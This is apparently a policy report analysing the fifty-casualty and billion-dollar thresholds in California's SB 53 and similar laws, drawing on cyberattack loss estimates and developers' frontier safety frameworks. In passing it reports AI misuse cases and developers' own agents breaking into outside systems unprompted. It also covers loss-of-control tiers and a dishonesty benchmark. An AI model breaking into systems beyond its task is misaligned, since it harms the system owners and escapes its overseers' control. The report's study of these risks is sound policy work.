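Estimates of the damage from WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017, fall on both sides of a billion dollars. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, put the potential cost at $4 billion, while other groups predicted hundreds of millions, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion*. Analysts quoted by Reinsurance News attribute an $8 billion estimate to Cyence. KnowBe4, a security-training company, claimed more than $1 billion for the first four days, counting lost data, lost productivity and harm to reputation (Johnson, 2017).

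In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. The cost estimate is unusually solid because it comes from UnitedHealth's own accounts, but it covers only that company's costs. In April UnitedHealth expected the attack to cost it up to $1.6 billion for the year, the figure Johansmeyer uses. By October it had raised its forecast to nearly $2.9 billion, as Healthcare Innovation's *UnitedHealth Bumps Change Hack Cost Estimate to Nearly $2.9B* (2024) reported, and the year-end total was $3.09 billion.

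Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, halted production for about five weeks from September 1, 2025, after a cyberattack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. It modelled a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion in losses across more than 5,000 organisations, according to its statement in teiss. The analysts used six measures, including business interruption, the cost of rebuilding computer systems and supply chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

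The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, but it caused a loss similar to that of a large cyberattack because so many companies ran the same software. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. Loss estimates from Cyence and another modelling firm, Parametrix, ranged from $1 billion to $5.4 billion, and Johansmeyer settled on $1.7 billion. The state laws would not cover an outage like this even if a frontier model had written the faulty update, because a mistake is not a cyberattack.

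| Event | Main estimate | Who made it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | White House | $8 billion to $10 billion; outliers of $3 billion and $57 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Cyence | Hundreds of millions to $8 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | UnitedHealth, from its accounts | Early forecasts were about half as large |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1.7 billion | Cyence | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |
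| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some damage estimates count only what insurers pay, while others count everything victims lose. Lloyd's (2017), the London insurance market, modelled two disasters and found that insurance would cover only 17 percent of the loss from a cloud service failure and 7 percent of the loss from a flaw in widely used software. An uncorrected estimate based on insurance claims could therefore be six to fourteen times too low.

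Insurance data can also show that an estimate is too high. Published estimates of the loss from the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, ran as high as $15.8 billion. Insurance executives privately told Johansmeyer that about $1 billion was more realistic, as he explains in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. He also lists the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, at $1 billion. The laws require more than $1 billion, so neither attack would clearly qualify even if all of the loss were property.

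Lost business is often the largest item, as it is in Lloyd's *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*. It is also the hardest to measure, because an estimator has to guess what a company would have sold and how many of those sales it will recover later. For Jaguar Land Rover, some analysts estimated losses of about £50 million a week during the shutdown, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*, which comes to about £250 million over five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's model implies more than £950 million for the carmaker, since The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025) reports that it would bear over half the total. The model includes rebuilding and a recovery that lasted into 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

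The rest of that total fell on suppliers and other businesses. The White House Council of Economic Advisers has pointed out that attacks can spill over from the first target to firms that trade with it. Its report put the national cost of malicious cyber activity in 2016 between $57 billion and $109 billion. UnitedHealth's estimate covers only its own costs, so it omits the losses of clinics that went unpaid.

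Estimators also have to decide which attacks to count as one event. The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated attacks on two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, as a single event because one group was probably responsible, the attacks came close together and the techniques were similar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. A court applying the single-incident rule need not follow that test, but it is one of the few used in practice. Even combined, the two attacks cost less than a billion dollars, at between £270 million and £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*.

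### Which of Change Healthcare's costs were property?

The Change Healthcare attack is the best one to analyze because UnitedHealth published the costs by type. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, by Becker's Hospital Review, lists them for 2024.

| Item | Amount | Damage to or loss of property? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | $2.2 billion | Yes for restoring systems and files; doubtful for extra medical bills |
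| Business disruption | $867 million | Doubtful, since it is mainly lost business |
| Loans to hospitals and doctors | $9.03 billion, of which borrowers had repaid $4.5 billion | No, except for loans that borrowers never repay |
| Hospitals' and doctors' own losses | Not in the total | Doubtful for late payments |

The loans are the largest figure and the easiest to dismiss as damage, because UnitedHealth was owed what it had lent and lost money only if a borrower defaulted.

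The first $595 million of direct response costs the company reported included both restoring the payment platform and medical expenses that arose because it suspended some of its care management, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs*. Restoring systems and files is repair, which should count as damage. The extra medical bills are a business expense, like overtime or lawyers' fees, and probably should not count.

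The year-end figure doesn't separate the two. Restoration alone would exceed the damage threshold if it made up more than 45 percent of the $2.2 billion. That seems likely, though not certain, because the attack forced a company to rebuild a national payment system. If business disruption also counted, the total would be three times the threshold even without medical bills. The AI laws would not have covered the attack anyway, because people carried it out.

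The Jaguar Land Rover attack is less likely to meet the threshold under the same analysis. Most of the $2.5 billion was lost manufacturing output at the carmaker and its suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*. If lost output was three-fifths of the total, the other losses would come to exactly $1 billion, and the law requires more than that. The attack, which its assessors call the most expensive in British history, could therefore fall short of California's threshold if unbuilt cars do not count as lost property.

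### What AI could change

AI could raise the number of attacks, help attackers reach larger targets or increase the damage from each successful attack. The argument for more attacks is the simplest. Skilled labour has been the main limit on the volume of attacks, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, argues that frontier models are removing that limit. Test results support this claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models completed its apprentice-level cyber tasks half of the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. These tests don't measure how much money a criminal would extract with a model.

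In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how AI could change the expected losses from cyberattacks. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and split each into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They first estimated each factor without AI, using past cases and expert review. For one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. They then simulated each scenario many times, drawing values from each expert's range, to get an expected yearly loss and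 a spread around it.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases in all seven, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the method, because they also gave ranges that were too narrow.

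Murray and colleagues advise, with good reason, against using their exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans predicted a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times larger. The models also leave out improvements in defence. They produce an expected yearly loss, which cannot show how often a single attack would exceed a fixed sum. A thousand attacks of one million dollars each add as much to the expected loss as one attack of a billion dollars, but only the billion-dollar attack could come near the damage threshold.

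The most relevant finding for the billion-dollar figure is that, in the ransomware scenarios, AI led to many more successful attacks on small companies but only modestly more on large ones. The pattern was less clear for critical infrastructure. More attackers targeted large installations as AI improved, particularly at a level of ability above that of the 2025 systems, but successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

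Reported cases from 2025 involved relatively small sums or had no published loss figure. Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used its Claude model in a campaign to extort at least 17 organisations, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than one percent of the billion-dollar threshold. In November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty targets in which Claude carried out most of the operation, but it published no loss figure. People approved the main steps of that campaign, so it might not meet the laws' condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight. In 2026, however, developers' own agents broke into outside systems with no attacker directing them.

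Insurers have modelled much larger disasters, which would do the same damage whether a person or an AI caused them. Johansmeyer cites a 2023 Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, and a 2015 one in which a blackout in the northeastern United States costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. He gives these estimates little credit because they were based on so few real losses. Another set of six extreme scenarios produced estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion.

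Insurers also worry that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare, huge events making up most of the expected cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies, but if one loss can exceed everything else they cover, each new policy adds more exposure to disaster than premium to pay for it.

### A worked estimate

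Estimates of how likely a cyber loss is remain largely qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). A rough calculation is still possible with three numbers:

expected billion-dollar attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success × share of successes that cost more than a billion dollars

The best evidence for the last number is an analysis of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to group claims by event and identified more than 150 events with at least two victims. They ranked the events by number of victims, as a stand-in for economic loss, and found that the sizes plausibly follow a power law in which an event ten times larger is about five and a half times rarer. An event the size of MOVEit, whose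 losses they estimate at one to two billion dollars, should happen about once every 4.2 years.

More than 150 events in five years is about 30 a year. Nobody has a count of failed attempts, so the estimate assumes 300 attempts a year with a 10 percent chance of success, which also gives 30. If 0.8 percent of successful attacks cost more than a billion dollars, there would be 0.24 such attacks a year, or one every 4.2 years. This is consistent with the record from 2020 to 2024, when Change Healthcare was the only attack that clearly cost more than a billion dollars, a rate of 0.2 a year. Three other events cost about a billion dollars or more, but one was the CrowdStrike outage, which wasn't an attack, and the other two cost almost exactly one billion.

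The table changes one input at a time to show the effects AI might have. Doubling every loss multiplies the share of events above a billion dollars by about 1.7, because losses follow a power law. The last column assumes that events are independent.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Share above $1 billion | Events per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.24 | 21% |
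| AI doubles attempts | 600 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.48 | 38% |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 300 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.48 | 38% |
| AI doubles the loss from each success | 300 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.40 | 33% |
| AI does all three | 600 | 20% | 1.3% | 1.60 | 80% |
| AI adds 600 attempts, all on small companies | 900 | 10% | 0.27% | 0.24 | 21% |

The last row shows that the upper end of the loss distribution matters most. More attempts and better odds of success make a billion-dollar loss more likely only if the extra attacks could be that large. Tripling the number of attempts has no effect if every extra attack is on a company too small to lose a billion dollars, and the increases that Murray and colleagues found for ransomware were mostly of that kind. Under the single-incident rule, losses from separate attacks cannot be added together to reach the threshold.

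Past cyberattacks suggest that damage can reach a billion dollars when an attack spreads between organisations or disrupts something many of them depend on. NotPetya and WannaCry spread by themselves from one organisation to the next. Change Healthcare, CDK and MOVEit each served thousands of other organisations, and Jaguar Land Rover supported a long chain of suppliers. An AI system that could disable a single widely used service would therefore do more to produce a billion-dollar event than one that found more weaknesses in separate small businesses.

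Losses could be larger or smaller than the power law implies. Henderson and colleagues found that two other curves, under which extreme events are rarer, fitted the claims slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. They also note that victims react. During NotPetya, companies that had heard the news switched off their computers before the malware reached them. If a model ran an attack at machine speed, victims might have less time to react, but that is speculation, and defenders can use AI too.

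The uncertainty is large even without accounting for AI. The estimated return period of 4.2 years has a standard deviation of 2.9 years. One standard deviation either way gives an event every 1.3 or 7.1 years, or a chance of about 54 or 13 percent in any one year. For an event ten times larger, the standard deviation is greater than the estimate.

The legal definition lowers the result further. If only a third of a typical loss is damage to or loss of property, the total loss must exceed three billion dollars, and the chance of such an event falls from 21 percent a year to about 10 percent. If a frontier model also acts without meaningful human oversight in only one of every ten such attacks, the chance of an attack that meets the definition is about 1 percent a year. But if AI doubles all three inputs and acts without that oversight in half of the attacks, the chance is about 30 percent,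 even with only a third of the loss counted. Nobody has good data on how much of the loss is property or how many attacks a model would run alone, so a developer could defend either answer.

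## How do developers apply the threshold before any harm occurs?

A developer has to judge whether its model poses a catastrophic risk before there are any casualties or losses to count. SB 53 specifies the size of the harm and says the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but it sets no minimum probability and prescribes no test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the July bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. That draft described the dangerous capabilities a model might have. The final text folds them into the definition of catastrophic risk, as the California State Assembly noted in September, and describes what a model does in the incident, so developers must work out for themselves which capabilities would lead to that conduct.

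Developers apply the threshold by building on their existing safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that companies publish policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have done so. Most of these policies depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To connect them to the legal threshold, a developer describes a scenario severe enough to meet it, identifies the capability a model would need in that scenario, and designs an evaluation with a pass mark to test for that capability.

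### Which figures the companies use

One of OpenAI's two sets of figures is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss in a single incident. These are California's figures, except that California also counts serious injuries. The omission probably matters little, because OpenAI also writes that the framework covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

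OpenAI calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company warns that the framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These amounts are at least 40 times California's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure.

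Yet both documents describe almost the same capabilities. The top two tiers for biological and cyber risk in the newer framework closely follow the "High" and "Critical" levels of the 2025 policy, in places word for word. A reasonable explanation is that a model that can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen might contribute to sixty deaths or six thousand. But the overlap suggests that the severity figure has little influence on what OpenAI tests.

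Anthropic also separates legal compliance from voluntary policy. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework sorts models into tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it may go beyond the law or differ from it. The first version of that policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe, but the company has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic prefers California's definition for legislation, and its policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would apply that definition to models trained with a tenth of SB 53's computing-power threshold.

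xAI, the developer of the Grok models, began with the most literal approach. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes California's definition in a footnote and declares that the document complies with the act. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dropped the definition and both figures. The new version borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and refers to "severe or systemic harm".

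Google and Meta describe severe harm in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks at the point where a model adds to expected harm "at severe scale". It also has a lower level for weapons attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" from cyberattacks. It also includes large-scale fraud against many separate victims, which the single-incident rule may exclude from the state laws.

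| Company | Document | Severity of harm | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm from a single incident | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | Proposal for legislation, 2026 | Catastrophic risk, in line with SB 53 | California's |
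| xAI | Framework of December 2025 | Catastrophic risk, quoted from SB 53 | California's |
| xAI | Framework of June 2026 | "Severe or systemic harm" | None |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Harm "at severe scale" | None in its capability levels |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | None in its cyber outcomes |

### A biological example

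Suppose a developer considers a scenario in which an amateur releases a known pathogen in a concert hall with 600 people inside. If a tenth of them become seriously ill, the 60 victims exceed the casualty threshold of fifty, but if a twentieth do, the 30 victims fall below it. Nobody can predict the rate that closely, so the sensible course is to treat any working release of a dangerous pathogen as above the threshold, after which the developer no longer needs the figure of fifty.

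The developer then asks what stops amateurs from doing this now. In its 2025 framework, xAI identified steps where a plotter would need help, including getting around controls on supplies, obtaining the pathogen and carrying out the laboratory methods. OpenAI describes the capability more generally as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables someone with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In 2025 Anthropic used a similar threshold, the ability to significantly assist people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon.

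The choice of baseline matters legally because SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from other foundation models. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, which predates today's AI chatbots, and Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI both fit this rule. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether rival models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. SB 53 lets Google release a model for that reason, but the risk still counts under the law.

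Next, the developer needs a test. The Virology Capabilities Test uses questions that dozens of virologists wrote about practical laboratory work, and BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find the mistake that researchers planted in a biology protocol. Suppose the developer decides in advance that a score below 30 percent on the virology test rules out the capability. A model that scores higher needs more investigation, because answering questions is easier than coaching a beginner through months of failed experiments. OpenAI also sets performance levels in advance for ruling out a capability, though its framework does not publish them. If the results don't rule it out, the company turns to human testers, outside experts and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

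Even a perfect test of a model's capability would not establish how likely catastrophic harm is. Suppose 20 amateurs attempt a release each year, one in a thousand would succeed without the model and one in a hundred with it, and a third of successful releases harm more than fifty people. The model then adds 0.06 releases above the threshold each year, or about one every 17 years. If safeguards stop nine-tenths of the added danger, the rate falls to one every 167 years. SB 53 does not specify whether either risk is "material". Companies often respond to this uncertainty with caution. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out, and Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 before determining that it needed to.

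xAI's 2025 framework included a numerical pass mark for deployment, though it measured safeguards and not capability. The model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A user who asked twenty such questions of a model that only just passed would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer, if each refusal were independent of the others. One answer would rarely be enough to make a weapon, so the pass mark was useful, but nobody could convert it into a chance of fifty deaths.

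### A cyber example

To apply the dollar threshold, a developer might imagine a model that, given one instruction, disables a company that processes payments for thousands of hospitals. The attack on Change Healthcare suggests that restoring such a company's systems could cost more than a billion dollars, so the scenario plausibly meets the threshold even without counting lost business.

The corresponding capability is in OpenAI's third cyber tier, which covers models that can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets "given only a high-level desired goal". One available test is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises in areas such as cryptography and web security. Suppose the developer decides that a model solving fewer than 20 could not run the attack. A score of 12 would then support ruling the scenario out. A score of 35 would not show that the model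 could bring down the payment company, because the exercises have no defenders. To find out, the developer would need a realistic simulated network or outside testers.

These tests measure a model's skill, but the size of the loss depends mostly on the target. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the criminals entered Change Healthcare with stolen login details through a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. A model could fail against hardened systems and still cause a billion dollars of damage at a badly defended company that many others rely on. Meta's first cyber scenario handles this better than a tier based on hardened targets, because it assumes security practices typical of the kind of organisation under attack.

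The companies also count attacks that the state laws omit. OpenAI's second cyber tier and several of Meta's scenarios cover models that help human hackers, whereas SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. A model can therefore reach a company's cyber tier without clearly posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Google's measure, expected harm, also rises with many small attacks, which the state laws do not add together.

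Test results can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 xAI reported that independent assessors had found its models worse than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and it relied on training them to refuse criminal requests. By June 2026 it considered frontier models running in agent software already able to give attackers "meaningful uplift" in planning and running campaigns.

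For loss of control, some companies don't set a severity figure. Meta explains that many of the possible harms are not reasonably foreseeable, so it defines its outcomes as failures of control, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow. That may be a sensible way to manage the danger, but it fits poorly with a legal definition that requires a foreseeable harm of a stated size. xAI's 2025 framework also used a pass mark for loss of control. The model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Passing would have provided almost no information about whether more than fifty people could be hurt.

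### What a regulator could check

If California's Attorney General doubted a company's conclusion that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, investigators could check whether the company ran the evaluations it had promised and whether outsiders took part. They could also compare the model's score with any numerical pass mark the company had published. A company may remove sensitive details from its published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years, so the evidence should still exist.

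It would be much harder to show that the company had put its capability threshold in the wrong place. Neither OpenAI's framework nor xAI's contains an estimate connecting a tier or a test score to fifty victims or a billion dollars, so investigators would have to produce their own. Google warns that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

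xAI moved in the other direction in June 2026, when it removed both numerical pass marks. Its framework still refers to risk tiers but does not set them out. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses, so the Attorney General could ask whether that is enough. But the act does not require the thresholds to be numbers, and a company that publishes none cannot be caught missing one.

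In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI rated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without following its own safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. An outsider could make that claim without estimating whether the model could cause a billion dollars of damage, because OpenAI had published both the rating and the framework.

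Outsiders will often have less information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group is right about California. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help, although an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without assessing whether the framework's thresholds make sense.

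SB 53 does not require California's officials to explain what "material" means, but incident reports may force them to take a position. According to the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services must set up a reporting system that collects the reasons an incident qualifies. A developer reporting harm from a catastrophic risk must therefore explain how it counted the victims or losses, and the office must review the report. The public may learn little from these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. New York's Department of Financial Services could go further by using its rulemaking power to make developers state the probability they treat as material, which would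 give investigators a number to check.

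## Do fifty deaths or a billion dollars amount to a catastrophe?

The state laws' definition of "catastrophic risk" has a lower limit but no upper one, so it covers anything from a poisoning with fifty-one victims to human extinction. Some people think the lower limit is too low to count as catastrophic. Others think it is so high that the law will fail to protect people in time. Supporters can defend it as a sensible threshold for requiring disclosure. Few people on any side discuss the two figures directly. Most of the arguments come from the debate over SB 1047, from scholars writing about much larger disasters, or from complaints about how little the laws require.

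### Fifty people

The casualty threshold is about the death toll of a serious plane crash. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. A 2009 airliner crash near Buffalo killed fifty, one too few to exceed the threshold on deaths alone.

The table compares these and other disasters with the thresholds. None of them involved an AI model, so the last column is based only on their size.

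| Event | People | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Uvalde school shooting, 2022 | 21 dead, 17 wounded | No |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010 | 29 dead, 2 injured | No |
| Airliner crash near Buffalo, 2009 | 50 dead | Not on deaths alone |
| Orlando nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 dead, 53 wounded | Yes, if two of the wounded had serious injuries |
| Fertilizer plant explosion in West, Texas, 2013 | 15 dead, more than 200 injured | Yes, if 36 of the injured had serious injuries |
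| Las Vegas shooting, 2017 | 60 dead, more than 400 wounded by gunfire | Yes |
| Collision near Washington, 2025 | 67 dead | Yes |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | 11 dead, 17 injured | Yes, because of the damage |
| Rana Plaza factory collapse, Bangladesh, 2013 | More than 1,100 dead | Yes |

Man-made disasters that kill more than fifty people at once are rare in the United States, but the threshold is easier to reach because serious injuries count as much as deaths. The Orlando shooting and the Texas explosion would qualify only because of the injuries.

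Most people would call any event in the table a catastrophe for the town where it happened. About a hundred people die on American roads every day, but few people call a day's road deaths a catastrophe, because they happen one or two at a time in different places. The single-incident rule reflects the same intuition.

### A billion dollars

Disasters that cost a billion dollars are much more common. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, a database that the research group took over from the federal government in 2025, lists 453 events since 1980 that cost the country at least that much in 2026 dollars. The 23 in 2025 cost about $115 billion and killed 276 people (Climate Central, *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters in 2025*, 2026). The average over the last decade was 20 a year (Climate Central, *Mid-2026 Update*, 2026). Worldwide, the insurance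 broker Aon (2026) counted 23 billion-dollar natural disasters in the first half of 2026, which matched the long-term average.

Weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars happen every few weeks in the United States, but they rarely kill fifty people. Twelve occurred in the first half of 2026, and together they killed at least 183 people. One winter storm caused 171 of those deaths, so the other eleven disasters killed about a dozen people in total.

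Fewer storms would pass the legal test than Climate Central's database suggests, because the database includes business interruption, which may not count as damage to or loss of property under the AI laws. The database leaves out health costs, environmental damage and losses further down the supply chain, but the AI laws probably wouldn't count most of those either.

A billion dollars is not a trivial loss. Homeowners and governments expect storms and prepare for them with forecasts, building codes and insurance. If one company's product began to cause losses of that size even once a year, the public would reasonably want to know beforehand. Insurers also use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller losses. Property Claim Services, which tracks losses for the American insurance industry, has long set its threshold at 25 million dollars in insured losses.

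### What scholars and Congress mean by a global catastrophe

Fifty deaths or a billion dollars is far below the figures that researchers use for the worst disasters. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) write that an event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not be a global catastrophe. An event with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would be one, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague and see no need for a precise cut-off.

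Baum's (2009) review of the book shortened this to events causing roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage "or more", which treats the editors' upper example, a clear case, as a minimum. Under the editors' wording, a disaster with two million deaths might qualify.

Bostrom and Cirkovic consider a disaster that kills 10,000 people or causes $10 billion in damage too small to be a global catastrophe. The AI laws' thresholds are 200 times lower for deaths and ten times lower for damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic also rate a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. A global catastrophe must affect a large part of humanity or future generations, and it must at least cause people significant harm. A chemical attack on one train station is intense but local, so it fails on scope whether it kills 51 people or 500.

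Congress defined global catastrophic risk without numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* describes it as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act also defines existential risk, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress could leave these definitions vague because private companies don't have to decide whether their products fall under them. Officials apply them instead, assessing the risks and reporting to Congress every ten years.

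These definitions are a weak basis for criticising the state laws, which never use the word "global". The same federal act separately defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that severely affects an area. That is a fairer comparison, but many events above the state threshold would not meet that definition either. Fifty-one injuries would hardly be an "extraordinary" level of casualties in Los Angeles, though they might be in a small town.

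### Do the two figures match each other?

If the drafters wanted both figures to represent the same amount of harm, fifty deaths should be about as bad as a billion dollars of damage. One way to test this is with the value of a statistical life, which the government uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in 2026, sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

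The value is based on what people will give up for a small reduction in risk. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, fifty deaths come to $710 million, which is 29 percent less than the damage figure. It would take about 70 deaths to reach a billion dollars. The two thresholds are closer than one would expect, given that the drafters apparently chose them separately. In the July 2025 print of SB 53, the casualty figure was 100 deaths, which would have come to $1.42 billion, or 42 percent more than the damage figure. Cutting it to fifty moved its dollar value from above the damage figure to below it.

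The casualty and dollar thresholds match much less closely if the victims survive, because the laws count a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) values an injury at a fraction of a death, from 0.3 percent for a minor injury to 59.3 percent for a critical one. The table applies those fractions to 51 victims, the smallest number that exceeds the casualty threshold.

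| What happens to the 51 victims | Value per victim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All die | $14.2 million | $724 million |
| All have critical injuries | $8.4 million | $429 million |
| All have severe injuries | $3.8 million | $193 million |
| All have serious injuries | $1.5 million | $76 million |

By this measure, about 670 serious injuries would equal a billion dollars. The department's "serious" category comes from a medical scale and may not match a court's definition of serious injury, but the gap between fifty and 670 is too large for that to matter much. The casualty threshold can therefore represent less than a tenth of the harm that the damage threshold does.

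The comparison has other limits. The value of a statistical life describes how people trade money against tiny risks of death, and nobody would accept $14.2 million to die. People may also dread fifty deaths in one attack more than fifty separate accidents, which would justify a higher value for deaths in a disaster. Most disasters also cause both deaths and financial damage, which the laws count separately. The winter storm of 2026 caused more than a billion dollars of damage, and its 171 deaths would add about $2.4 billion at the department's rate.

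The mismatch between the casualty and dollar thresholds is easy to defend, because a legislature can reasonably decide that a company should plan for an attack that maims fifty-one people before it plans for one that destroys $900 million worth of warehouses.

### The objection that the figures are too low

The best argument for a higher threshold is that the label "catastrophic" affects how much attention a risk gets. A company's report might discuss an engineered pandemic and a gas attack with sixty injuries under the same heading, and a busy official might not see how different they are. If most "catastrophic risks" are the size of a plane crash, readers may take the term less seriously when a developer uses it for something that could kill millions. The academic definitions and the much larger figures in some developers' own policies support this concern.

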